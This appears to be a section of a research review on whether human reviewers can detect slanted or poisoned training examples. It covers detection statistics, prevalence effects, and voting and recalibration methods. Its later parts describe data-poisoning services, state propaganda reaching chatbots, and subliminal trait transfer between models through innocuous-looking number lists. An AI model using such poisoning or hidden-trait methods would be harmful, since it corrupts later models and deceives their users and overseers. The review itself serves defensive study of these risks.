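### What makes a fault visible

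The table arranges the main results by what a reviewer would have needed to see the fault. Rows from different studies are only roughly comparable, because the people, the tasks and the difficulty of the faults differed.

| Fault | What would expose it | Who checked | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit in a value | The source table, on the screen | Crowdworkers (Beck and colleagues) | 82% |
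| Value from the wrong year or scope | The source table, on the screen | Crowdworkers (Beck and colleagues) | about 77% |
| Value that breaks a definition | A rule, on the screen | Crowdworkers (Beck and colleagues) | 31% |
| Wrong answer with a persuasive argument | A long passage, on the screen | Skilled readers (Wen and colleagues) | 30% to 35% |
| Wrong rating for a mammogram | The image and medical training | Radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% to 46% |
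| Major errors of method | The paper and knowledge of methods | Journal reviewers (Schroter and colleagues) | 29% to 33% |
| Planted omissions | The source document, which was not available | Physicians (cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*) | about 25% to 33% |

People seem to catch faults they can see on the page and miss those they need a rule or outside knowledge to recognize. The first three rows support this interpretation well, because the same people did the same task and only the type of error changed.

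The next two rows fit less neatly. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage on the screen, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed, and they had three minutes. The radiologists could see every mammogram, and when the suggestions were right, even the least experienced group rated about 80% correctly. Both groups had the evidence, but using it took time or independent judgment, and they had already been given an answer they could accept. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports more generally that people defer to a suggestion more often when it is harder to check.

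People seem to catch faults that a quick comparison exposes, if they have a reason to make that comparison. Reviewers can find even omissions when they have the right document. The curators of the IEDB, a database of immunology research, copy data from published papers, and other experts then check the records. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* reports that reviewers found 192 problems in a sample of 97 papers. In 74 cases, the curator had left out data that the paper contained. Only 10 problems were typing errors, presumably because the curators had already corrected most of those themselves. The study does not show how many omissions the reviewers also missed.

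*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* combined 27 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the sources they cited. In about 12% of cases, the article seriously misrepresented the source or cited one that did not support the statement. This figure doesn't measure how often peer reviewers catch such errors, because they may have caught others before publication. But it does show that expert review leaves many errors that anyone with access to the cited source could find.

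Rules seem to work better when reviewers must apply them one at a time. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online tool based on a standard list of what such reports must contain. After a short online course, they spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process. Inadequate reporting is often an omission, and with the list, reviewers could answer a series of specific questions instead of searching generally for gaps. Palomino and colleagues' crowdworkers similarly improved when they had to count the arguments on each side.

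Without such a list, omissions are hard for machines to catch too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through 11 AI systems and configurations. The best caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

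This suggests that a reviewer reading the parking answers with the council's proposal beside her would probably notice a wrong price. She would be less likely to notice that "tax" and "slap" break a rule about loaded wording, even if the rule were in the codebook.

### Errors with a right answer and slant without one

Unlike a planted error, a slanted emphasis may have no right answer. Two careful reviewers can agree on every fact about the parking charge and still disagree about whether it is unfair for an answer to give the shopkeepers two sentences and the bus service one.

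This difference probably makes planted-error studies overestimate how much slant reviewers would catch. A reviewer who senses a slant has to decide whether it is serious enough to report, and may have to defend that view to a colleague who does not see it, whereas she can be certain of a wrong digit and prove it. She is therefore likely to be more reluctant to flag a slant, even if she notices slants as often as errors.

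Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than other errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a language model that checked clinical notes scored 0.94 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.83 on a set physicians had curated. Constructed errors might stand out from the surrounding text to human reviewers too.

Planted-error tests can also understate how often reviewers catch slant, because researchers decide how difficult the errors are and may choose hard ones to make a test informative. The language models detected Litvak's first set of errors so easily that he replaced it with subtler ones. Reviewers who catch 30% of such errors might catch more of the crude slant, such as an answer that praises one brand of car in every paragraph. Srivastav and colleagues' annotators recognised obvious slant nearly every time, though they knew what to look for. For mild slant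 in a single short answer, the planted-error rates are more likely to be too high.

The lack of a right answer also makes false alarms hard to measure. Schroter and colleagues report how many planted errors reviewers found, but not how often they objected to something sound. Litvak could not measure false alarms either, because the original papers had uncatalogued faults of their own. With slant, the number of real faults depends on what someone counts as slanted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that even in medicine, the share of clinical notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict a standard the researchers applied. A reviewer who flagged half of those notes would have flagged too many under the first standard and too few under the second.

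## What happens when slanted examples are rare

False or faulty items were common in most of the experiments so far, but a training dataset might contain only a few slanted examples per thousand. Most of the examples reviewers flag would then be clean, even if the reviewers were just as skilled. Reviewers may also become more reluctant to flag anything, and so miss more of the slanted examples.

### Why most flags would be wrong

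Suppose a reviewer flags 70% of slanted examples and 20% of clean ones. If she receives 10,000 examples and 1% are slanted, she flags 70 of the 100 slanted examples and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 70 of her 2,050 flags are right, a precision of 3.4%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The probability that a flagged example is slanted equals the share of all examples that are both slanted and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged for any reason:

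precision = (hit rate × prevalence) / (hit rate × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies the formula to this reviewer and to a more cautious colleague with nearly the same d'.

| Prevalence of slanted examples | Precision at 70% hits, 20% false alarms | Precision at 30% hits, 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 91% |
| 10% | 28% | 53% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
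| 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

When slanted examples are rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate, because nearly all the examples are clean. If 1% of examples were slanted and the first reviewer caught them all, her precision would rise only to 4.8%. At her current hit rate, she could flag no more than about 0.7% of the clean examples if half of her flags were to be right. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that judges examples.

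If a second reviewer with the same rates independently checked the 2,050 flagged examples, she would flag 49 slanted ones and 396 clean ones. Precision would rise to only 11%, and 21 of the slanted examples that the first reviewer caught would go back into the dataset.

People tend to ignore prevalence when they estimate such figures, a mistake Kahneman and Tversky called base-rate neglect. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) recommends the known remedy of counting cases in whole numbers instead of multiplying percentages. A manager who knows only that reviewers catch 70% of slanted examples might expect most flags to be right. Seeing 70 correct flags next to 1,980 false ones makes the problem much harder to overlook.

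### How false flags make reviewers stricter

The prevalence effect is the tendency to answer "clean" more often as targets become rarer, and so to miss a larger share of them. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. They missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when half did. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) attribute this result mainly to a stricter cutoff, meaning that people needed stronger evidence before they reported a weapon.

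False alarms help cause the shift. When targets are rare, a larger share of a person's mistakes are false alarms, because most items are clean. Someone who learns about each mistake may try to correct the imbalance by flagging less. Lyu and colleagues tested this explanation by asking people to judge whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Participants who learned after each answer whether it was right called fewer dots blue once blue dots were rare. Without feedback, the same people called more dots blue. Their d' stayed about the same in both conditions.

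The effect could be large for the reviewer with 10,000 examples. Suppose she learns from her project that about 28 of every 29 flags were wrong, and she becomes as cautious as her colleague, flagging only 3% of clean examples. Her hit rate would fall from 70% to about 30%, even if her skill stayed the same. She would raise almost 1,700 fewer false alarms, but miss 70 of the 100 slanted examples instead of 30.

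Rarity can affect experts' judgments too. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Both groups looked for blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast when the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the experts changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably.

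The novices also stayed strict after the feedback stopped. Those who had just finished a round with feedback, which ended with rare targets, began the next round with a c of 0.89, although half of the cells were now blast cells. Novices who started without feedback had a c of 0.04. At a d' of about 0.7, roughly the novices' level, reviewers would catch 29% of targets with a c of 0.89 and 62% with a c of 0.04. A data project that trains reviewers on mostly clean examples and corrects each mistake could therefore make them reluctant to flag examples after the training ends.

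But most data reviewers get little feedback on individual examples, and rarity can then have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) found that people without feedback widened their idea of "blue" as blue dots became rarer. Similarly, when unethical research proposals became rare, people judged more of the ambiguous ones to be unethical. Slant has no sharp boundary, so it is more like an unethical proposal than a gun in a suitcase. A reviewer who rarely sees serious slant might begin to object to wording she would once have accepted.

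A reviewer's expectations probably matter too. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that even without feedback, people become stricter about what they call a target if they know that targets are rare. A reviewer who assumes that nearly everything in a dataset is honest may therefore flag fewer examples, as she might if many of her flags had been overturned. A reviewer who has been told to look for slant, but not how common it is, could flag more.

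Software flags can also burden reviewers. In a dissertation on automated alerts, Colcombe found that when the alerts included more false alarms, people did worse on a second task they were doing at the same time. That task involved tracking and memory, so the result is only a loose guide to how false alarms affect reading.

Professional moderators seem able to reject many false flags. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Google that marks parts of a video that may break a rule. The researchers set it so that at least 40% of its marks would be right, and moderators accepted 35% of the marks. Of the segments moderators reported, 56% were violations the system had not marked. The similarity between 40% and 35% does not prove that moderators accepted the right marks. Correct marks were also far more common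 than in a stream where only 3.4% are correct. The study did not vary how common violations were, so it did not test the prevalence effect.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

If reviewers become strict enough about what they flag, adding more of them can reduce the number of slanted examples a project catches. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) showed this effect in data from an earlier experiment on blast cells. The 57 students who took part knew the proportion of blast cells before each block of images and got no feedback after practice. When 10% of the cells were blast cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average.

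Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of catching a given target, and three reviewers vote independently. The majority catches the target if all three flag it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The vote does worse than one person when

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) < p

Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 2p² − 3p + 1 > 0, which factors as (2p − 1)(p − 1) > 0. For any p between 0 and 1, the second factor is negative, so the first must be negative too, which means p is below one half.

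At the students' average hit rate of 48.9%, the loss is tiny, since the formula gives 48.4% for a majority of three. The loss grows quickly as reviewers become stricter. If each reviewer catches 30% of targets, a majority of three catches 22% and a majority of seven catches 13%.

The students' actual answers followed the predicted pattern. Epping and colleagues drew groups of one, three, five and seven answers for each image, and larger groups missed a larger share of blast cells when these made up 10% of the images. In a similar experiment with 39 students and 25% prevalence, larger groups missed fewer. Voting therefore fails once the typical reviewer misses more than half of the targets, whatever their prevalence. This can happen even when faults are common, as it did with the *BMJ*'s reviewers.

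The formula also assumes that all targets are equally hard to spot, but real ones vary. Voting improves detection of slant that most reviewers can see but worsens it for slant that most of them miss, so in a dataset with both kinds, it would tend to remove the blatant examples and leave the subtle ones.

Acting on any single reviewer's flag avoids this loss but produces many more false alarms. Three independent reviewers as cautious as the colleague in the table would together flag 66% of slanted examples and 8.7% of clean ones. At 1% prevalence, only 7% of the flagged examples would be slanted, so someone would have to check about 14 flagged examples to find each slanted one.

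### Tests with emails and statements

Phishing emails are closer to slanted training examples than blood cells or coloured dots are, because they are written to look ordinary while steering the reader toward something harmful. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. However, each participant in the 1% condition saw only three attacks, so that result may be imprecise.

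A later study, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), failed to reproduce the finding. It used real emails and a larger set of messages, and phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of them, depending on the group. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of phishing emails they missed, how well they told phishing from ordinary email, or how readily they flagged messages. Prevalence may still have an effect, since a study with very few phishing emails per person can easily miss a moderate one.

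In one of the three experiments in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021), people were worse at telling phishing from legitimate email when phishing was rare. A shift in their cutoff for calling an email phishing would not by itself cause this. But detection was close to chance in all three experiments, and participants were overconfident. Making targets more common would not help much if people can barely recognise them at any prevalence.

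Tests with true and false statements more clearly support a shift in cutoff, although false statements were never very rare in these tests. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes work by Orchinik and colleagues, who found that people accepted false information more often when most of what they saw was true, and rejected true information more often when most of what they saw was false.

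*Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports three studies with figures for both kinds of error. When 70% of all statements were false, participants accepted 15% to 19% of new false statements about facts the researchers classed as known. When only 30% were false, they accepted 19% to 29%. Sensitivity (d'), calculated from the average answers, is about 1.6 in the first condition and 1.5 in the second, so most of the change came from a greater readiness to answer "true".

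Participants were more likely to accept false statements they had seen before. When 30% of statements were false, they accepted between 29% and 44% of the known false statements they had already seen. Planting the same false claim in many training examples therefore gives it more influence on the model and may also make it more believable to reviewers each time they see it.

These studies suggest that reviewers would miss a larger share of slanted examples when most of the dataset is clean. They don't show how much larger that share would be if only a few examples in a thousand were slanted, because the only text experiments that tested rates as low as 1% used phishing emails, and their results conflict.

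### Long sessions

When slanted examples are rare, reviewers usually read for long stretches without finding one. In Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues' *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), 24 people watched strings of internet addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key when two matched. They caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. Overall, they caught 72% when matches appeared in 5% of updates and 83% when they appeared in 20%.

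Pace seems to have mattered more than rarity. Participants caught 89% of matches, whether common or rare, when a new line appeared every 7.5 seconds. When one appeared every 3.75 seconds, they caught 77% of the common matches and 56% of the rare ones. With six people in each group, this difference in how much rarity mattered fell just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, giving reviewers enough time might reduce the effect of rarity. However, reading prose may not tire people at the same rate as matching strings of digits.

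Loth and colleagues reported a similar decline for news in *Can Humans Tell?*. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30. Participants chose how many items to judge, and the median was 12. Fewer than a quarter judged more than 22, so the decline comes from an unusually persistent minority. The data also has the inconsistencies described earlier.

As readers tired, they answered "fake" more often, whereas a bored data reviewer might approve everything. This may be because participants knew they were being tested on fake news and machine writing. In a dataset with few slanted examples, a reviewer who increasingly answered "slanted" would mostly raise false alarms, and a drift toward "clean" would mostly go unnoticed.

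Fatigue may also affect some judgments more than others. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) refers to a larger analysis in which people became worse at recognising fake news over time but stayed about as good at recognising machine writing. Judging truth may take more effort than judging style. Judging whether an answer leaves out one side of a dispute probably takes at least as much effort as judging truth.

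### Changing what reviewers practise on

Projects can change how common slant seems by choosing what to put in the gold items, without changing the dataset. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants again looked for blast cells. A third of the images were gold items, which came with immediate feedback and determined participants' scores. The rest came with no feedback, and 20% of them showed blast cells.

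For some participants, 20% of the gold items were blast cells too. These participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells among the other images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the normal cells. For the rest, 50% of the gold items were blast cells. They missed fewer blast cells and wrongly flagged more normal cells, so their two error rates were closer together. A lower cutoff for calling a cell a blast would produce this pattern even if people were no better at telling the cells apart.

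Balanced gold items also fix a scoring problem. If slanted examples were as rare among gold items as in the real data, ranking reviewers by accuracy would reward those who flag nothing. For example, when 1% of gold items are slanted, a reviewer who never flags anything is 99% accurate, while one who catches 70% of slanted examples and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones is 80% accurate. When half are slanted, the first reviewer is 50% accurate and the second is 75% accurate.

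The drawback is more false alarms, which matter far more at 1% prevalence than at 20%. Projects also still need realistic gold items to estimate how well reviewers do in ordinary work. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets: one for feedback, with as many targets as the project needs to correct the bias, and one for measurement, with the same prevalence as the real data. It is unclear how well this would work in a project where gold items make up 5% of the work instead of a third.

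Rewards may help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search: reward diminishes the low prevalence effect* found that rewards reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets in a visual search task. But Beck and colleagues' bonus for accuracy did not consistently help people find errors in text, so a reward may need to be tied to catching the rare items.

### Using probabilities and recalibrating them

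In half of the conditions on DiagnosUs, participants answered yes or no to whether a cell was a blast cell. In the other half, they gave the probability that it was. With unbalanced gold items, individuals missed about as many blast cells in both formats. But when Epping and colleagues combined nine answers per image, groups that voted yes or no missed 28% of blast cells, and groups whose probabilities were averaged missed far fewer.

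Averaging reviewers' estimates can preserve doubts that a majority vote discards. Suppose five reviewers think there is a 40% chance that an answer is slanted, and four think there is a 90% chance. The answer would pass a majority vote by five to four, but the average estimate is 62%, so a project that flags anything above 50% would catch it.

Even averages can be too low when targets are rare. In one set of group averages on DiagnosUs, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were in fact blast cells, and a cutoff of 50% missed them all. Recalibration corrects this with a formula fitted to the gold items, where the right answers are known:

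ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. Raising β increases every probability, while α controls how far the probabilities spread from 50%. For example, with α at 1 and β at 1.1, an average of 40% becomes 67%, which is enough to turn a miss into a hit.

The correction's effect depended heavily on where Epping and colleagues applied it. When they fitted it to each person separately, with unbalanced gold items, individuals' miss rate rose to nearly 60% and their false alarm rate fell to about 3%. One reason may be too little data, since someone who completed the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 13 blast cells among the gold items. Another is that a person who cannot distinguish the cells well should seldom be more than 50% sure that a cell is the rare kind, so even well-calibrated probabilities can lead to many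 misses.

Groups of nine missed about 55% of blast cells after this individual correction. When Epping and colleagues then fitted a second correction to the group averages, misses fell to about 9% and false alarms remained near 3%. Because the second correction preserves the order of the averages, the groups must already have been ranking most blast cells above most normal ones, but with the cutoff in the wrong place. Epping and colleagues did not test the second correction on uncorrected individual answers, so the individual correction may have been unnecessary.

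The errors also passed into models trained on the labels. An image classifier trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blast cells, compared with 28% for the votes themselves. Classifiers trained on the group-corrected labels missed the fewest in the condition with unbalanced gold items. A text filter trained on reviewers' flags could also miss the kinds of examples the reviewers miss.

All of these items were images of cells, and pathologists had supplied the right answers. A project reviewing text for slant would have to decide what counts as slanted and write its own gold items, and the correction might not work for kinds of slant that those items left out. A correction fitted to balanced gold items would also overstate the probability of slant in a mostly clean dataset, unless the project adjusted it for prevalence.

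Even if the best result carried over unchanged, with 91% of slanted examples caught and 3% of clean ones flagged, only 23% of flagged examples would be slanted if slanted examples made up 1% of the data. Recalibration can only use suspicions that reviewers already have. If nine reviewers all miss that the parking answer omits the supporters' case, they will give it the same low probability of being slanted as a fair answer, and no formula can then separate the two.

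## Evidence from training datasets

Researchers have found deliberately faulty text and state-controlled news in the web data that developers use to build training sets. They mostly found it by tracing where the text came from, and only a few studies asked people to judge the text itself.

### An audit of deliberately faulty text

Zhang and colleagues came close to testing human review of real poisoned data when they audited Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty material to web crawlers. They collected 2,000 responses from the live service in August 2026 and sampled 322 documents, about half code and half prose. Three members of the team checked every document for four kinds of fault: calls to software functions that don't exist, misuse of functions that do, false factual claims and broken logic. By majority vote, 219 documents (68%) had at least one fault.

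The faults were easy to miss. One sample was a short report of a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. Another was valid code with two branches swapped, so it saved an empty value whenever there was real data to save.

The annotators nevertheless agreed almost perfectly, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.92. Since 68% of the documents were faulty, this means any two annotators gave the same verdict on about 97% of all the documents. Trained annotators looking for propaganda in news articles agreed far less, probably because judgments about slant, unlike those about these faults, often have no right answer.

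The audit probably overstates how well ordinary reviewers would do. The annotators knew that every document came from a service that advertises its output as poisoned, so they had good reason to check each claim. The sample also contained no genuine documents, so the audit provides no false alarm rate.

The annotators' agreement also doesn't show that they found every faulty document. They missed nearly a third of the faulty documents if Poison Fountain put an error in everything it produced, but they may have missed none if it sometimes produced clean text.

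More importantly, all four criteria concern errors, so an annotator could use them to reject only one of the four slanted parking answers, the one with the false claim.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the same criteria to six language models, none of which matched the human verdicts closely enough to replace the annotators. Kappas between the models' verdicts and the human ones ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. If a model flagged the same share of documents as the annotators did, these values would mean agreement on roughly 63% to 81% of documents.

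A public pipeline of automatic filters kept 93.6% of the code samples and left the share of faulty ones almost unchanged, at 65.2%. Three pipelines for prose kept only 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, but most of the removals came from a single formatting rule, which rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages scored Poison Fountain's prose slightly higher than ordinary pages from FineWeb, a widely used public training dataset.

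Very little of this material has turned up in training data so far. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, the public web archive that FineWeb's pages come from. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed. They also scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from Nepenthes, a tool for trapping crawlers.

These counts are minimums. The version of FineWeb that was searched ends in June 2025, six months before Poison Fountain was released. The archive search covered only addresses disclosed on Reddit, and because Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, nobody can find its output elsewhere by searching for copies of known examples. The code pipeline that Zhang and colleagues tested takes its files from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload Poison Fountain's faulty code to one.

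### State media in web data

News from state outlets is much more common. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public multilingual training dataset, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They looked for shared five-word sequences and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

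A reviewer who read 20 randomly chosen Chinese documents would probably see no state-coordinated text. If she read 20 documents about a subject with the highest match rate, about five would contain some. She might find the second batch harder to judge, because the official way of describing the subject could start to look normal.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media by web address instead. They listed more than 1,000 addresses belonging to state outlets, then extracted every matching page from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. After dropping the least represented countries and languages, they had 118 million articles in 114 languages.

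State media made up only 0.2% of Chinese pages by this method, about an eighth of the share Waight and colleagues found. The two teams searched different datasets, but the difference in methods probably explains part of the gap. A search by address finds only pages on an outlet's own site, while a search for shared wording also finds copies on other sites. Showing reviewers each document's address would therefore expose some state media but miss the copies on other sites.

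Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but state media as a whole became less common over the same period. Multiplying that share by state media's share of all English pages gives the approximate share of all English pages that came from these outlets.

| Pages from | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
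| Government-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets gained only a little, while independent public broadcasters almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. These omissions slanted the dataset without making any page more one-sided, and a reviewer reading the remaining pages would have no way to notice which ones were missing.

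The size of the shift depends partly on how the researchers classified the outlets. They applied 2025 ratings to every year, and the rating of the American agency that runs Voice of America had just changed from independent to controlled. With 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little other text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Roughly 60% of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages come from controlled outlets. In Norwegian Nynorsk, state media supply 7.7% of pages, but all of those come from independent public broadcasting, so a high share of state media is not necessarily a sign of propaganda.

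State-controlled outlets publish plenty of text that a fact-checker would pass. Russian state media emphasise who holds territory when covering the war in Ukraine, while Ukrainian state media emphasise internationally recognised borders. A sentence about who administers Crimea can be accurate and still leave out that most of the world regards the peninsula as Ukrainian.

### How state media affect models

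Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training the model Llama 2 on state-coordinated documents. Training on as few as 6,400 documents made its Chinese-language answers about China's politics more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

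Commercial models seem to have learned from the same material. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state-coordinated media, they completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. They also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

Nine people judged pairs of these answers blind and rated the Chinese-language one as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. This shows that people can perceive a consistent difference in slant when they compare two answers with a specific question in mind. The figure doesn't measure their accuracy, because nobody knows in how many pairs the Chinese-language answer really was more favourable.

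Comparing languages cannot show that state media caused the difference, since Chinese and English texts differ in many other ways. But Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to a government in its country's main language. Where the press was freest, there was little difference between languages.

### What reaches chatbot answers

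According to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, the Moscow-based propaganda network Pravda aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

The network also shows why blocking known addresses is a weak safeguard. The European Union began sanctioning the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and by March 2026 its sanctions covered at least 17 Russian media entities. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how the network continues to circulate material from sanctioned outlets. A reviewer with a list of banned sites could approve an article from one of them if it appeared at a different address.

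Tests of how often chatbots repeat such material give very different results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July, they asked six popular chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

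That same month, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that chatbots were citing Russian propaganda. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can cite an outlet to reject its claim. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT said that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But sources may sometimes have affected accuracy, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded.

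The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots refer to Russian sources. In research described by The Insider, they did so in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to openly manipulative ones.

The least encouraging figures come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, whereas the NPR test used stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, so the NPR test's failure rate should be lower.

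The difference in coverage may explain much of the gap. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones plentiful. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. A project could therefore reduce the influence of a false claim by adding accurate text about it, even if reviewers missed some bad examples.

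None of these results isolates the effect of training data. All six chatbots in the NPR test could search the web, and GDI attributes its results to models retrieving the few sites that cover a topic. Retrieval alone can change an answer. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media articles to consult on territorial disputes, the answers shifted toward that country's claims.

The individual answers are more informative to a data reviewer than the averages, because she may have to judge answers like them. One of the NPR questions was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video made to look like the magazine's.

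Meta AI did add that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. A reviewer would see a respected source and a note of caution, both of which normally suggest a careful answer. She would have to search for the article to discover that it did not exist. If she approved the answer, a false story from a web search could enter the training data for a later model.

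### Traits that readers cannot find in the data

Few studies have directly tested whether people can find tampered training examples. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2024) notes that earlier research had not done this directly and thoroughly, and reports that people flagged subtler examples less often.

In subliminal learning, there may be nothing for a reader to flag. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can pick up a trait from text written by another model, even though the text has no apparent connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.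 They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student had never seen the instruction about cats, but in many versions of the experiment it named them as its favourite animal more often than before fine-tuning.

A reviewer could read all 10,000 lists with unlimited time, a good codebook and web access, and still have no reason to object to any of them, so her d' for this trait would be zero. The influence lies in which digits the teacher chose. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues traced it to the points where the teacher and the student would have predicted different tokens. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared.

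The most important condition is that the teacher and student start from the same base model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, explain why with a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the teacher and student started with the same parameters, a single, sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

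The theorem does not guarantee a visible change in behaviour, though, and in practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. They found subliminal learning only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was usually strongest when this set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

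The effect also depended on testing the student in much the same setting as it was trained in. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. In one version of the experiment, training raised this to 50.4% when the conversation opened with the same standard instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% when it opened without instructions. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

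These failures may not apply to every model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and models in the GPT-4.1 family, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA is necessary there too.

Most of the traits in these experiments were harmless preferences. Egan and colleagues warn that a politically biased model could pass on its bias through code or mathematical reasoning it writes as training data, although their experiments used animal preferences. Developers have the most reason for concern when they train a new model on text from a closely related one. In that case, knowing which model wrote the data is more useful than reading it.

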